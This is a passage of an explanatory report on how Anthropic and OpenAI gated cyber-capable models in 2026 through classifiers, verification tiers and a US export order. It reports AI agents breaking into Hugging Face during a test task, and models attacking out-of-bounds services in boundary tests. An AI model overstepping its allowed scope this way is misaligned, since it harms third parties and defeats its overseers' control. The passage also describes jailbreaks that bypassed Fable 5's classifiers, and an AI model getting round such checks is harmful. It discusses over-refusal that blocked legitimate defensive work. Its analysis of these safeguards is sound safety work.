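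The lack of known victims is only moderately reassuring. Someone who used FREAK or Logjam would have left few signs, since the browser showed the connection as secure and the server received what looked like an outdated client's request for an export cipher. DROWN was easier to detect because it required tens of thousands of SSLv2 connections, which an operator who kept logs could look for. If the NSA used 1,024-bit precomputation, that would have been the hardest to notice, because the agency would only have needed to record traffic and decrypt it on its own computers.

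## Claude Mythos and Claude Fable: one model with two levels of safeguards

Export ciphers stayed on web servers for 15 years partly because every operator had to switch them off separately. Anthropic hosts its Claude models, so it needs only a day to change what all its customers get. Between April and December 2026 it changed the terms of access to its strongest model several times. In April only about 50 organisations could use Claude Mythos Preview. By October an independent researcher with a paid account could apply for a Mythos model with reduced safeguards.

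### Project Glasswing

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) announced on 7 April that Anthropic's new general-purpose model was "strikingly capable at computer security tasks". Anthropic therefore kept the model from the public and set up Project Glasswing, which gave it to selected organisations so they could find and repair flaws in their own software. The first recipients included Amazon, Apple and Microsoft (Nolan, *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*, 2026). Google and Nvidia also took part.

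The plan was to give defenders a head start. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, and might release them without safeguards against misuse. On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the project, including suppliers of power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. Many of the new partners maintain software that other organisations depend on. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had also received access.

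By then the original partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. Anthropic's update did not report how many of these they had fixed, but it did report that checking, reporting and patching flaws had replaced finding them as the slow part of the work. The clearest figure for repairs is in Anthropic's *Defense at the pace threats now demand*, which reports that Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, used Mythos Preview to ship 271 additional fixes in its April release, more than 20 times its monthly average. Mozilla has a large and experienced security team, so its pace is probably a poor guide to that of a water company or a small open-source project.

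The backlog matters because a head start helps defenders only if they use it to fix flaws. If a partner finds a flaw but does not fix it, an attacker with another developer's model can find the same flaw a few months later.

Some people gained access to Mythos Preview without authorisation, despite the careful choice of partners. This was less serious than a theft of the model's weights, because Anthropic could still cut off access.

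### The June release

On 9 June Anthropic released a new model under two names. Any customer could use Claude Fable 5. Claude Mythos 5, which had its cybersecurity safeguards lifted, went to the organisations that already had Mythos Preview. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) described these organisations as a small number of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, and said Anthropic was deploying the model in collaboration with the US government.

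The weights of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are identical, so the difference between them comes from the classifiers around the model. In Anthropic's apps, a request to Fable 5 went through these steps:

1. The classifiers checked the conversation for restricted subjects and for signs of a jailbreak.
2. If they found nothing, Fable 5 answered, and the user got essentially the same answer as a Mythos 5 user would have.
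3. If they flagged the request, they stopped Fable 5 from responding.
4. The app passed the request to Claude Opus 4.8, the next most capable model, and told the user which model had answered.

Developers' own programs send requests to Claude through an application programming interface (API). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which reports on the models' tests and risks, explains that by default the API blocked a flagged request and returned the reason. The developer could then send the request to another model or switch on fallback, which did so automatically.

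The restricted subjects included cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. The system card also describes a classifier for work on building frontier language models, such as designing AI chips or the systems that train a model across many computers. Anthropic worried about speeding up other developers who might lack comparable safeguards. It also has a commercial interest in not helping its rivals, and its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models. This safeguard at first worked differently from the others, but two days after the release, Anthropic changed it to use the same fallback to an Opus model.

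### Why biology was restricted so broadly

Anthropic's earlier models blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. For Fable 5, Anthropic extended the fallback to most requests about biology and chemistry, partly because the model was much better at real scientific work.

One of the tests behind this decision paired six biologists, three of them specialists in plant disease, with experts in using language models. Each pair had 16 hours to plan how to protect rice from an imagined new strain of a fungal disease. Two of the three non-specialist pairs beat every specialist pair on both scientific quality and feasibility. Expert graders estimated that such plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. Six pairs are too few to show that Mythos 5 makes specialist knowledge unnecessary, and the test did not include making the plans work in a laboratory.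 But the same help could be useful to someone designing a disease.

Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new biological or chemical weapon, though it said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. It thought the model without safeguards could significantly help a well-resourced group. It also acknowledged that a determined and sophisticated state might have a significant chance of getting those abilities, for example by stealing the weights. The classifiers would not protect against theft of the weights, because they are separate from the model.

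### Testing the safeguards

In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards strong enough to release such a model to everyone. It described the challenge as making them both strong and precise. A week later, it said Fable 5's safeguards were ready. Anthropic had made them strong partly by giving up precision, and it said they were stricter than it would like.

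The evidence that the safeguards were strong was fairly good. In a bug bounty, Anthropic paid outside researchers to look for weaknesses, and they found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of testing. Another outside tester sent Fable 5 single requests for help with cyberattacks, some using 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none. But a thousand hours is about six months of full-time work for one person, much less than criminals would collectively put into attacking a model used around the world. Single requests are also easier to screen than a long project that an attacker has divided into harmless-looking parts.

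The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, got further, making progress towards a universal jailbreak during a brief initial period of testing, although it did not complete one. This result was more worrying than the bounty's because the institute had so little time. Later in June, another jailbreak prompted the US export controls on both models.

### What the wide margin cost users

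Fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions involved a fallback, but one fallback in the middle of a long programming task can affect much of the work that follows.

When Fable 5 returned in July, many users thought Anthropic had made it less intelligent. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that an outside benchmarking company found within a day that the weights had not changed, but a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. paddo says this happened quietly, whereas Anthropic had promised to tell users. Both may be right, because Anthropic's apps displayed a notice, but the API recorded the switch only in the data it returned to the developer's program, and the person using that program might never see it.

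Anthropic then narrowed the safeguards in stages. In August it cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% but continued to restrict dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). A reduction this large suggests that most of the original blocks had stopped harmless questions. *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (Axios, 2026) gives the same figure for the launch of Fable 5.1 in September. It was probably describing the August change, because Anthropic said that Fable 5.1 had the same biology safeguards as its predecessor.

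The cybersecurity safeguards changed in September, and some users could expect roughly 60% fewer interventions per session. Under the new rule, described in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Fable 5.1 would look for flaws in source code for anyone, but not in compiled programs, the machine-readable form in which companies usually distribute software. Defenders normally have the source code of the software they maintain, while attackers often have only the compiled version, so the rule separates the two groups reasonably well without identity checks. It works less well for defenders who need to examine a supplier's product or malware, and for popular open-source software, whose source code attackers can read too.

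Fable 5.1's safeguards still blocked some harmless defensive work, more often than those of Opus 5, a less capable public model. Anthropic called this a "wider safety margin" and said Fable 5.1's greater skill justified it. For security work that Fable 5.1's safeguards blocked, Anthropic recommended Opus 5 with the reduced safeguards available to verified users. Until the verification programme included Mythos, a defender could therefore get more help from the weaker model.

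### Results without direct access

In August Anthropic found a way for more defenders to benefit from Mythos 5 without being able to give it instructions. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that direct access poses the greatest risk, because a malicious user can try to steer the model towards harmful work. A product that returns only a suggested patch or a security alert is much less useful to such a user.

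Claude Security, Anthropic's tool for scanning source code, began using Mythos 5 on this basis. Any company on an Enterprise plan could choose code to scan, and the tool returned a list of flaws with severity ratings and suggested patches. A person had to approve each patch. Anthropic also began working with security companies to build Mythos 5 into their products in a similar way.

This reduces the risk but does not remove it, because a list of a program's flaws is useful to attackers as well as to the program's owner. Anthropic says the tool is for code that the customer owns.

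### The Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic already had a scheme that let vetted security professionals use its Opus and Sonnet models with reduced safeguards. In October it reorganised the scheme into three access tiers and added Mythos to all of them (Anthropic, *Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). Two of the tiers cover penetration testing, which means attacking a system, with its owner's permission, to find its weaknesses.

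| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, checking whether a flaw is real | Penetration testing and writing exploits | Penetration testing of critical systems, such as power grids and transfers between banks |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit for organisations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
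| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

An individual applying for Defense Access must show a government photo ID and describe their security work, and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation must give its legal name, address and registration number. It must also attest that its staff use multi-factor authentication and that it replaces its API keys, the passwords that programs use, at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, the programme bans long-lived keys and requires a login method that resists phishing.

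Red Team Access requires evidence of professional work. An established penetration testing company can qualify with one recognised credential, such as an accreditation from CREST, an industry body, or a recent public credit for discovering a flaw. A smaller company without such a credential needs all of the following:

- a business registration at least a year old
- public information about its testing services
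- at least two testers with certificates in offensive security
- a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months

A company's in-house team must document the company's security programme, name the team's leader, show evidence of the team's skill, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. The company must also attest that it runs background checks, controls its users' devices and limits their outgoing network connections. Specialized Access also requires a single company login and managed devices with malware protection.

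These rules are much more detailed than a check of an organisation's name, and address the risk that the wrong person inside or near an approved organisation will use the model. Anthropic enforces some of them itself. For example, if an organisation exceeds its user limit in Anthropic's developer console, all its workspaces lose the reduced safeguards until it is back within the limit. For others, such as background checks, Anthropic relies on the organisation's attestation.

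The US government takes part in reviewing every application for Specialized Access, which would include one from a foreign company that tests its own country's power grid. Applicants must show that they have permission to test critical systems and explain which activities Red Team Access would block. Running a power grid is not enough to qualify, and Anthropic expects Defense Access to suit most infrastructure operators.

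Approval covers only work on an organisation's own systems and independent searches for flaws under the programme's rules. A company that wants to use Claude for its clients needs separate permission for each service. Clients may receive finished work that the company's staff have reviewed, but they may not give the model instructions or see its raw answers. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model directly.

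No tier permits mass destruction of data, extortion, physical damage or election interference. If Anthropic sees activity that violates its policies, it can narrow or withdraw access at any time in its "sole discretion". Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

### Life sciences researchers

Organisations verified for cybersecurity work, even those with Specialized Access, are still subject to the ordinary biology classifiers. Researchers who need fewer restrictions on biology apply to the separate Life Sciences Verification Program. When Anthropic announced its plans for biology access in June, it described a model without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cybersecurity safeguards still in place. It intended to begin with a small number of researchers from various organisations.

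The name Mythos therefore covers more than one combination of safeguards. Keeping the subjects separate limits the damage if Anthropic approves the wrong applicant, because someone who gains access by posing as a penetration tester does not also get help with virology. The August changes to Fable 5 probably reduced the number of biologists who needed verification, but virologists and toxicologists still had good reason to apply.

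### Where Fable and Mythos differ

Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives test results for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which came out in November. For most ordinary work, such as programming and business tasks, it gives a score only for Fable 5.2. It gives separate scores for Mythos 5.2 where Fable's safeguards intervene.

| Test | Fable 5.2 | Mythos 5.2 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific research tasks (Terminal-Bench-Science) | 74.6% | 75.3% | 58.7% |
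| Cybersecurity scenarios (CyScenarioBench) | Not given | 76.3% | 67.6% without safeguards |
| Finding known flaws again (CVE Rediscovery) | Not given | 89.6% | 81.3% without safeguards |
| Designing proteins that bind to a target | Not given | 85.1% | 82.6% without safeguards |

The safeguards lowered Fable 5.2's score on the scientific tasks by less than one percentage point. They had lowered Fable 5.1's score more on Terminal-Bench, a test of work done through typed computer commands, where it scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1. According to paddo, the cybersecurity safeguards caused this loss on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. Because the two tests differ, the smaller loss is not evidence that the safeguards became more precise between September and November.

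For cybersecurity, the best available comparison comes from the 5.1 models. In Anthropic's tests, the classifiers intervened so consistently that Fable 5.1 performed almost identically to its fallback, Opus 4.8, and Anthropic did not report separate results for it. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* says that most applications still send flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, while flagged biology requests go to the newer Opus 5. A public user would therefore probably score well below Mythos 5.2 on the cybersecurity tests, and below Opus 5.5 run without safeguards.

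How much the stronger model adds depends on the work. Anthropic tested whether its models could find new flaws in open-source software. Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 78.7% of attempts and Opus 5 in 79.4%, so for finding flaws the stronger model had no advantage. The models then differed greatly in a test of turning known Firefox flaws into working exploits:

| Model | Full exploits in 250 attempts | Success rate |
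|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 245 | 98.0% |
| Mythos 5 | 221 | 88.4% |
| Opus 5 | 131 | 52.4% |

Mozilla had already repaired these flaws, and the test left out several of the browser's defences, so Mythos 5.1's 98% success rate would not hold against a real browser. But the results suggest that Mythos's main advantage over Opus 5 is in exploiting flaws rather than finding them. That supports Anthropic's decision to let everyone search source code for flaws while restricting help with exploits.

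### The critics' case

Anthropic chose the Glasswing partners, and some of the first were among the world's richest technology companies. A small security company could be as skilled as a Glasswing partner and still have worse tools. Axios had this kind of advantage in mind when it called AI companies kingmakers.

Anthropic says in its defence that it chose organisations whose software a very large number of people depend on. That explains the choice of Apple and Microsoft better than a choice between two similar water companies. Anthropic also said in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, and that it was working to widen access. In August it announced $35 million in credits for improving the security of open-source software, after giving $4 million in direct donations through Glasswing. The credits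 are for using Claude, so they also help Anthropic's business. The October rules were a more substantial answer because applicants could now see what evidence they needed, though Anthropic still decides which applications to approve.

Critics also suspected a marketing motive. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* accepts that Anthropic's caution may have been justified, but finds "elements of a publicity stunt" in the limited release. It argues that a company whose model outperforms its rivals' has little to lose by attracting attention while preparing to sell the model. Announcing that a model is too dangerous for the public does advertise its power, but Mozilla's 271 fixes are good evidence that the ability was real. Anthropic had also said in April that it hoped to offer a model of this class to everyone once it had adequate safeguards, and it did so two months later.

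Defenders who were not partners made the more practical complaint that Fable's safeguards stopped them from doing legitimate work. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of these interventions. His company benefits when customers use several models, but Anthropic's own figures support the complaint. Anthropic replied that it had deliberately started with conservative safeguards and would improve them over time, and the reductions in August and September bear this out. Anthropic warns that even users approved through verification may still meet refusals and blocks on work that their tier allows.

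## OpenAI's Daybreak: verified users and specially trained models

Anthropic separates Fable from Mythos mainly with classifiers. OpenAI also relaxes its outer safeguards for approved users, but since April 2026 it has trained separate models for security work as well. It offers both to users it has vetted through a trusted-access programme. The programme began as Trusted Access for Cyber and is now part of Daybreak, OpenAI's range of security products.

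### From a pilot to two tiers

OpenAI started the programme on 5 February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programming. This was the first model OpenAI had rated "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, its rules for judging how dangerous a model's abilities are and what precautions they require. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could fully automate a cyberattack, but added stronger safeguards as a precaution.

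OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) acknowledged that such restrictions had always interfered with legitimate work. Individuals could now verify their identity to reduce these interruptions. Teams that needed a more permissive model could express interest in an invitation-only tier.

In April, a week after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI began expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, which it had trained to refuse less and to analyse compiled programs without their source code. Only vetted security companies, organisations and researchers could use it. According to SecureWorld's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.4-Cyber, Expands Trusted Access Program*, US government agencies could not use it at first, though OpenAI was discussing access with them.

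GPT-5.5-Cyber followed in May as a preview for defenders of critical infrastructure. In June, OpenAI gave about 30 partners an updated version. CyberMaterial reports that this version reproduced 85.6% of the known flaws in the CyberGym test, up from 81.8% for the preview.

On 10 August OpenAI reorganised the programme into two tiers. Daybreak Blue gave approved users the general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, without the outer screening for cybersecurity requests. OpenAI recommended this tier for most defenders, whose work includes reviewing code, analysing malware and responding to attacks. Daybreak Red added the specially trained models, including the new GPT-5.6-Cyber, for penetration testing and advanced research into software flaws. Google's Fairwind Program resembles Blue. It offers vetted defenders Gemini 4 Argon without its cybersecurity safeguards, according to *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused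 AI model* (Shao, 2026).

### Identity checks and hand-picked partners

OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) set out the principle behind the April expansion. To avoid arbitrary decisions about who gets access, OpenAI would use clear, objective criteria, such as identity checks, and automate them over time. It did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", which was roughly what Anthropic had just done by choosing the Glasswing partners.

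According to Willison (2026), individuals submit a photograph of a government ID, which a company called Persona processes. This check is cheap enough to offer to thousands of people, and an engineer at a small charity can pass it as easily as one at Microsoft. But it establishes only who someone is, so a criminal with valid ID can pass, and so can an honest tester who doesn't have permission to attack a particular system. The check is still useful because OpenAI can connect any abuse to a real person, which should deter some people.

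OpenAI has released each of its most permissive models first to a limited group, and it has never relied on identity checks alone to decide who can use them. Its listed criteria still include the applicant's intended use and ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem, neither of which an ID can show. The second criterion probably favours well-known companies, and it is hard to see how anyone could assess it objectively.

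Two days after the April announcement, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) restated the principle, saying that defenders should get access broadly but that "access should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards". This version describes the programme better, because identity checks opened the lower tier to many people while OpenAI continued to choose who got the strongest tools.

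### What the completion test measures

OpenAI's August test of advanced security requests also included GPT-5.5-Cyber, which Red users already had.

| Model | Access | Requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public, with all safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Daybreak Blue, without the outer screening | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

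The result for GPT-5.5-Cyber supports a complaint reported in Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) that many defenders were getting high refusal rates from all the leading developers' models. OpenAI meant GPT-5.5-Cyber for people it had already vetted, yet the model failed to complete more than two in five of these requests. OpenAI says researchers had told it about persistent refusals, and that it trained the August model partly in response.

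These percentages measure willingness much more than skill. OpenAI counted how often a model responded to a request, so a willing but mediocre model could score well. The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday* also describes the jump to 95.0% as a change in compliance rather than raw intelligence. The test also cannot show how well GPT-5.6-Cyber recognises malicious requests, since a model that answered every request would score 100%.

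In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6-Cyber was better than the general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at turning known flaws into working exploits on the ExploitGym test. It was also better at finding new flaws in open-source software, demonstrating their most serious consequences and judging their severity correctly. But GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher on a test of finding and reporting flaws. OpenAI thinks this was because GPT-5.6-Cyber sometimes wrote shorter, less detailed reports.

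In ExploitBench, a model must fully exploit a flaw in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. This test is harder than ExploitGym because it leaves more of the browser's defences on and gives the model less information. With the standard limit of 300 turns, the general model, GPT-5.6 Sol under Blue, also performed best here and used fewer tokens. The gap narrowed when OpenAI doubled the limit.

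GPT-5.6 Sol therefore completed almost none of the requests in one test but was the best exploit writer in another. The general model already had much of the skill, but its safeguards kept most people from using it. The extra training still helped specialists. OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two new flaws in V8 that an attacker could have combined, and Google fixed the more serious one. The chief technology officer of SpecterOps, a security company with early access, said that in under a day the model had finished work that earlier models had failed to resolve over several weeks.

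### Access to the GPT-6 models

Three days before it launched the two tiers, OpenAI delayed its next general model, Astra. OpenAI said at the time that, after testing, it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities, the level above High. GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September with a Critical rating. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), this means that with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step.

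Anyone could use Astra for ordinary work, but at first only a group of testers could use it for advanced cybersecurity. OpenAI said before the release that it would later extend this access through Daybreak Blue. Its current access rules show that it has done so only in part.

| Model | Public tier | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
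| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the user's organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, with a separate approval |

Blue alone no longer relaxes the safeguards on the newest models. An analyst with Blue who chooses GPT-6.2 Astra gets the same safeguards as any other customer, and has to use an older model to get fewer refusals. Anthropic's verified users had the same problem with Fable 5.1 before October.

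Independent researchers are worse off, because only businesses can now apply for Red, though OpenAI says some individuals may have it as an exception. In August, OpenAI had described both tiers as available to approved individuals as well as organisations. In November, it began extending early testing of Astra under Blue to more organisations and individual researchers, so a few people have better access than the table shows.

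Anthropic and OpenAI have in a sense swapped approaches to access. Anthropic began with hand-picked partners and now lets individuals apply for Mythos. Individuals have no general way to apply for fewer refusals on OpenAI's newest models, although the company began by promising objective checks open to everyone.

Astra's Critical rating probably explains much of this. Organisations can also provide controls that someone working alone usually cannot, such as an administrator who decides which colleagues get access. OpenAI also has a commercial reason to concentrate on organisations, since Shao reports that it sees security as an important way to increase sales to businesses.

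GPT-6 Cyber, released on 5 November, has the strictest conditions. It is a version of Astra with further training for security research, and it is also rated Critical. OpenAI first offered it to a select group of Red customers and planned to add the rest over the following weeks. Red customers without the separate approval can still use GPT-5.6-Cyber, which is also the default when a program requests the latest Red model, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak Red*.

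OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber beats Astra on most security tasks. Its researchers used the model to find 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in Firefox and to write working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers. Of the Linux flaws, 588 were previously unknown. A July study using GPT-5.6 Sol produced less than a fifth as many Linux exploits, but the two efforts were separate, so the model may not account for the whole difference.

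*OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) reports that Irregular, an outside security laboratory, found a smaller gap between GPT-6 Cyber and Astra. Irregular judged the two broadly comparable, except that GPT-6 Cyber did better on long tasks with many steps. Neither model got past the fully hardened targets in OpenAI's tests. If Irregular is right, approved users again mostly get a model that is more willing to use skills the public model already has.

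### The conditions of approval

An individual must be at least 18 to join Daybreak. Since 1 September every individual account has also needed a hardware security key, a small device that the user must have to log in, so a stolen password alone is not enough. In May OpenAI let organisations meet a similar requirement by attesting that their own login system resists phishing.

An administrator must apply on an organisation's behalf, and approval takes effect only when someone turns on access for particular employees or internal projects. GPT-6 Cyber also requires a security setup that OpenAI verifies. By default, programs can use it only from networks OpenAI has approved, so a stolen API key alone would not give access.

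OpenAI monitors how approved customers use its models. Many business customers prefer zero data retention, under which OpenAI does not keep their requests, but Daybreak does not include it automatically. In April OpenAI warned that it might limit zero-retention use of its permissive models, particularly through other companies' platforms, where it may know less about the user and the purpose. The concern is reasonable, because an identity check at the start cannot detect an account stolen later or an employee who turns to crime.

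OpenAI warns that buying a contract does not guarantee approval. Customers may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test. They may not resell their access, build it into a product or pass it on to clients. Companies that want to serve clients need a separate partner agreement. In August OpenAI began allowing firms such as Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike and Cisco to use the models in their security products and services. A small business without Daybreak access can therefore benefit from the models by paying one of these firms.

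Safeguards can still block some requests from approved users, even under Red. A customer whose clearly defensive request is blocked has to send the details to OpenAI's support team. OpenAI has good reasons to keep some limits. When it described the programme in May, it said safeguards would continue to block verified defenders from stealing passwords, deploying malware or attacking other people's systems.

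### When the model exceeds its instructions

In August OpenAI wrote that models with reduced safeguards carry additional risks, "whether from misuse or misalignment". Vetting users mainly protects against misuse, in which a person uses the model to do harm. Misalignment, in which the model acts in ways its user did not intend, can harm a trustworthy user as easily as a criminal.

In July, AI agents in OpenAI's test environments broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while working on an assigned task. Identity checks would not have prevented the break-in, because OpenAI itself was the user. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6-Cyber was not involved.

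OpenAI advises Daybreak customers to run security work in isolated environments, away from important systems and the open internet, and to specify which systems the model may touch. It also encourages them to use an automatic review of risky actions before the model carries them out.

OpenAI then tried to reduce the problem through training. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model that finds exploitable flaws while staying within the limits researchers set. To test this, OpenAI gave models a difficult assignment and surrounded it with out-of-bounds services that were deliberately easy to break into. Without safety instructions, GPT-5.6-Cyber attacked something out of bounds in 5.51% of runs. GPT-6 Cyber did so in 0.07%, and OpenAI observed no violations once it added the instructions.

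This is a large improvement, but OpenAI designed both the training and the test, and the boundaries of a real company's network are often less clear. The older model's rate also matters because customers are still using it. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to a select group, it began opening GPT-5.6-Cyber to every Red customer.

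## The June 2026 US export order on Anthropic's models

The US government first tried to sort access to AI by country. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 put close allies in the first tier, countries under US arms embargoes, such as China and Russia, in the third, and all other countries in the second. According to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, the rule banned exports of advanced chips to the third tier and was the first to control model weights. It covered models trained with more than a set amount of computing, except open-weight models. Nobody could send the covered weights to the third tier. Elsewhere, only companies with headquarters in the first tier could store them, and only in highly secure data centres. The rule did not control the use of hosted models, so a customer abroad could still send requests to a model in the United States.

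In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the Diffusion Rule because it "would have stifled American innovation". Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes the rule as rescinded, while Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a policy of not enforcing it. Either way, developers no longer had to follow it. Thirteen months later the same administration restricted two models far more broadly than the rule would have.

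### From the executive order to the return of Fable 5

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. Lawfare reports that the White House had cancelled an earlier signing ceremony hours beforehand, after calls from David Sacks, its former AI adviser, and other technology leaders. The version Trump signed 12 days later cut the government's early access to new models from 90 days to 30.

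*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) made the director of the NSA responsible for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their cyber abilities. Other agencies had 60 days to help design a voluntary framework around this decision. Under the framework, a developer could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom officials would help choose. The order said that these provisions did not authorise mandatory licensing of new models.

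Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, before the framework existed. The government had helped test Fable 5's safeguards, and a person close to the company told Reuters reporter Freifeld that officials had approved the release.

At 5:21pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Its main demand, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), was that Anthropic get an individual licence before exporting either model anywhere in the world or making it available to any "foreign person", even one in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic switched off both models for all customers that night and left its other models running.

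Lutnick first eased the order two weeks later, in a letter of 26 June described in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for organisations on an attached list. Their foreign employees could use the model too, as could Anthropic's. Anthropic said the organisations operated or defended critical infrastructure in the United States. Fable 5 remained unavailable, although it had much stronger safeguards than Mythos 5. This makes sense if the government trusted a short list of known users more than it trusted the safeguards.

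On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised the government early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, quick reports of significant jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Although it no longer needed a licence, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government on which other Glasswing partners, American and foreign, could regain access to Mythos 5.

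### Why a rule about foreigners shut out Americans

The letter did not forbid Americans from using Fable 5. But the order took effect immediately, and Anthropic said it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the export rules define a foreign person as anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. A French engineer on a temporary visa in Chicago would count, as would a company incorporated abroad. Anthropic would have had to check the status of hundreds of millions of users, including its business customers' employees. The identity checks in trusted-access programmes work because they cover far fewer people, who can wait days for an answer.

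Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the government knew all this and wanted Fable 5 off the market for everyone. The officials' accounts support this. One told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government strengthened its own security. Sacks said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the model or withdraw it, which would also have affected Americans. The government probably used a rule about foreigners because export law gave it a quick way to act, and it had no comparable law for recalling an AI model.

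### The Amazon report

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also supplies it with computing power. The researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and produce code showing how to exploit one of them.

Anthropic then tested other models on the same material. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested could produce the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap model. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had exposed only routine defensive work, which Fable 5's classifiers blocked as part of their wide safety margin.

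Anthropic ran these tests itself and badly wanted the model back, but anyone with the Amazon report and access to the other models can easily repeat the comparison. It shows that the results in the report gave an attacker nothing new. It is weaker evidence about what the same bypass might have produced on harder targets, though Anthropic says the technique did not unlock any ability specific to Mythos. Two days after the order, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the government to lift it.

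The new classifier Anthropic trained to block the technique also stops harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. If Anthropic is right about the Amazon report, its customers put up with those extra interruptions so that the classifier can block something they could get from Haiku.

Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, traces the dispute to a disagreement over whether to control a model only if it gives an adversary something they can't already get elsewhere, or to control any model with a sensitive ability, however common that ability has become. Anthropic's defence depends on the first approach. The second would cover nearly every frontier model, but Hoefer takes it seriously because a government cannot recall an ability once it has spread, and proof that a model offers something new may come too late. The second approach is also easier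 to administer, since officials do not have to track what every other model can do.

### A scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic argued that the dispute had escalated partly because nobody had an agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. It began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The first version has four criteria:

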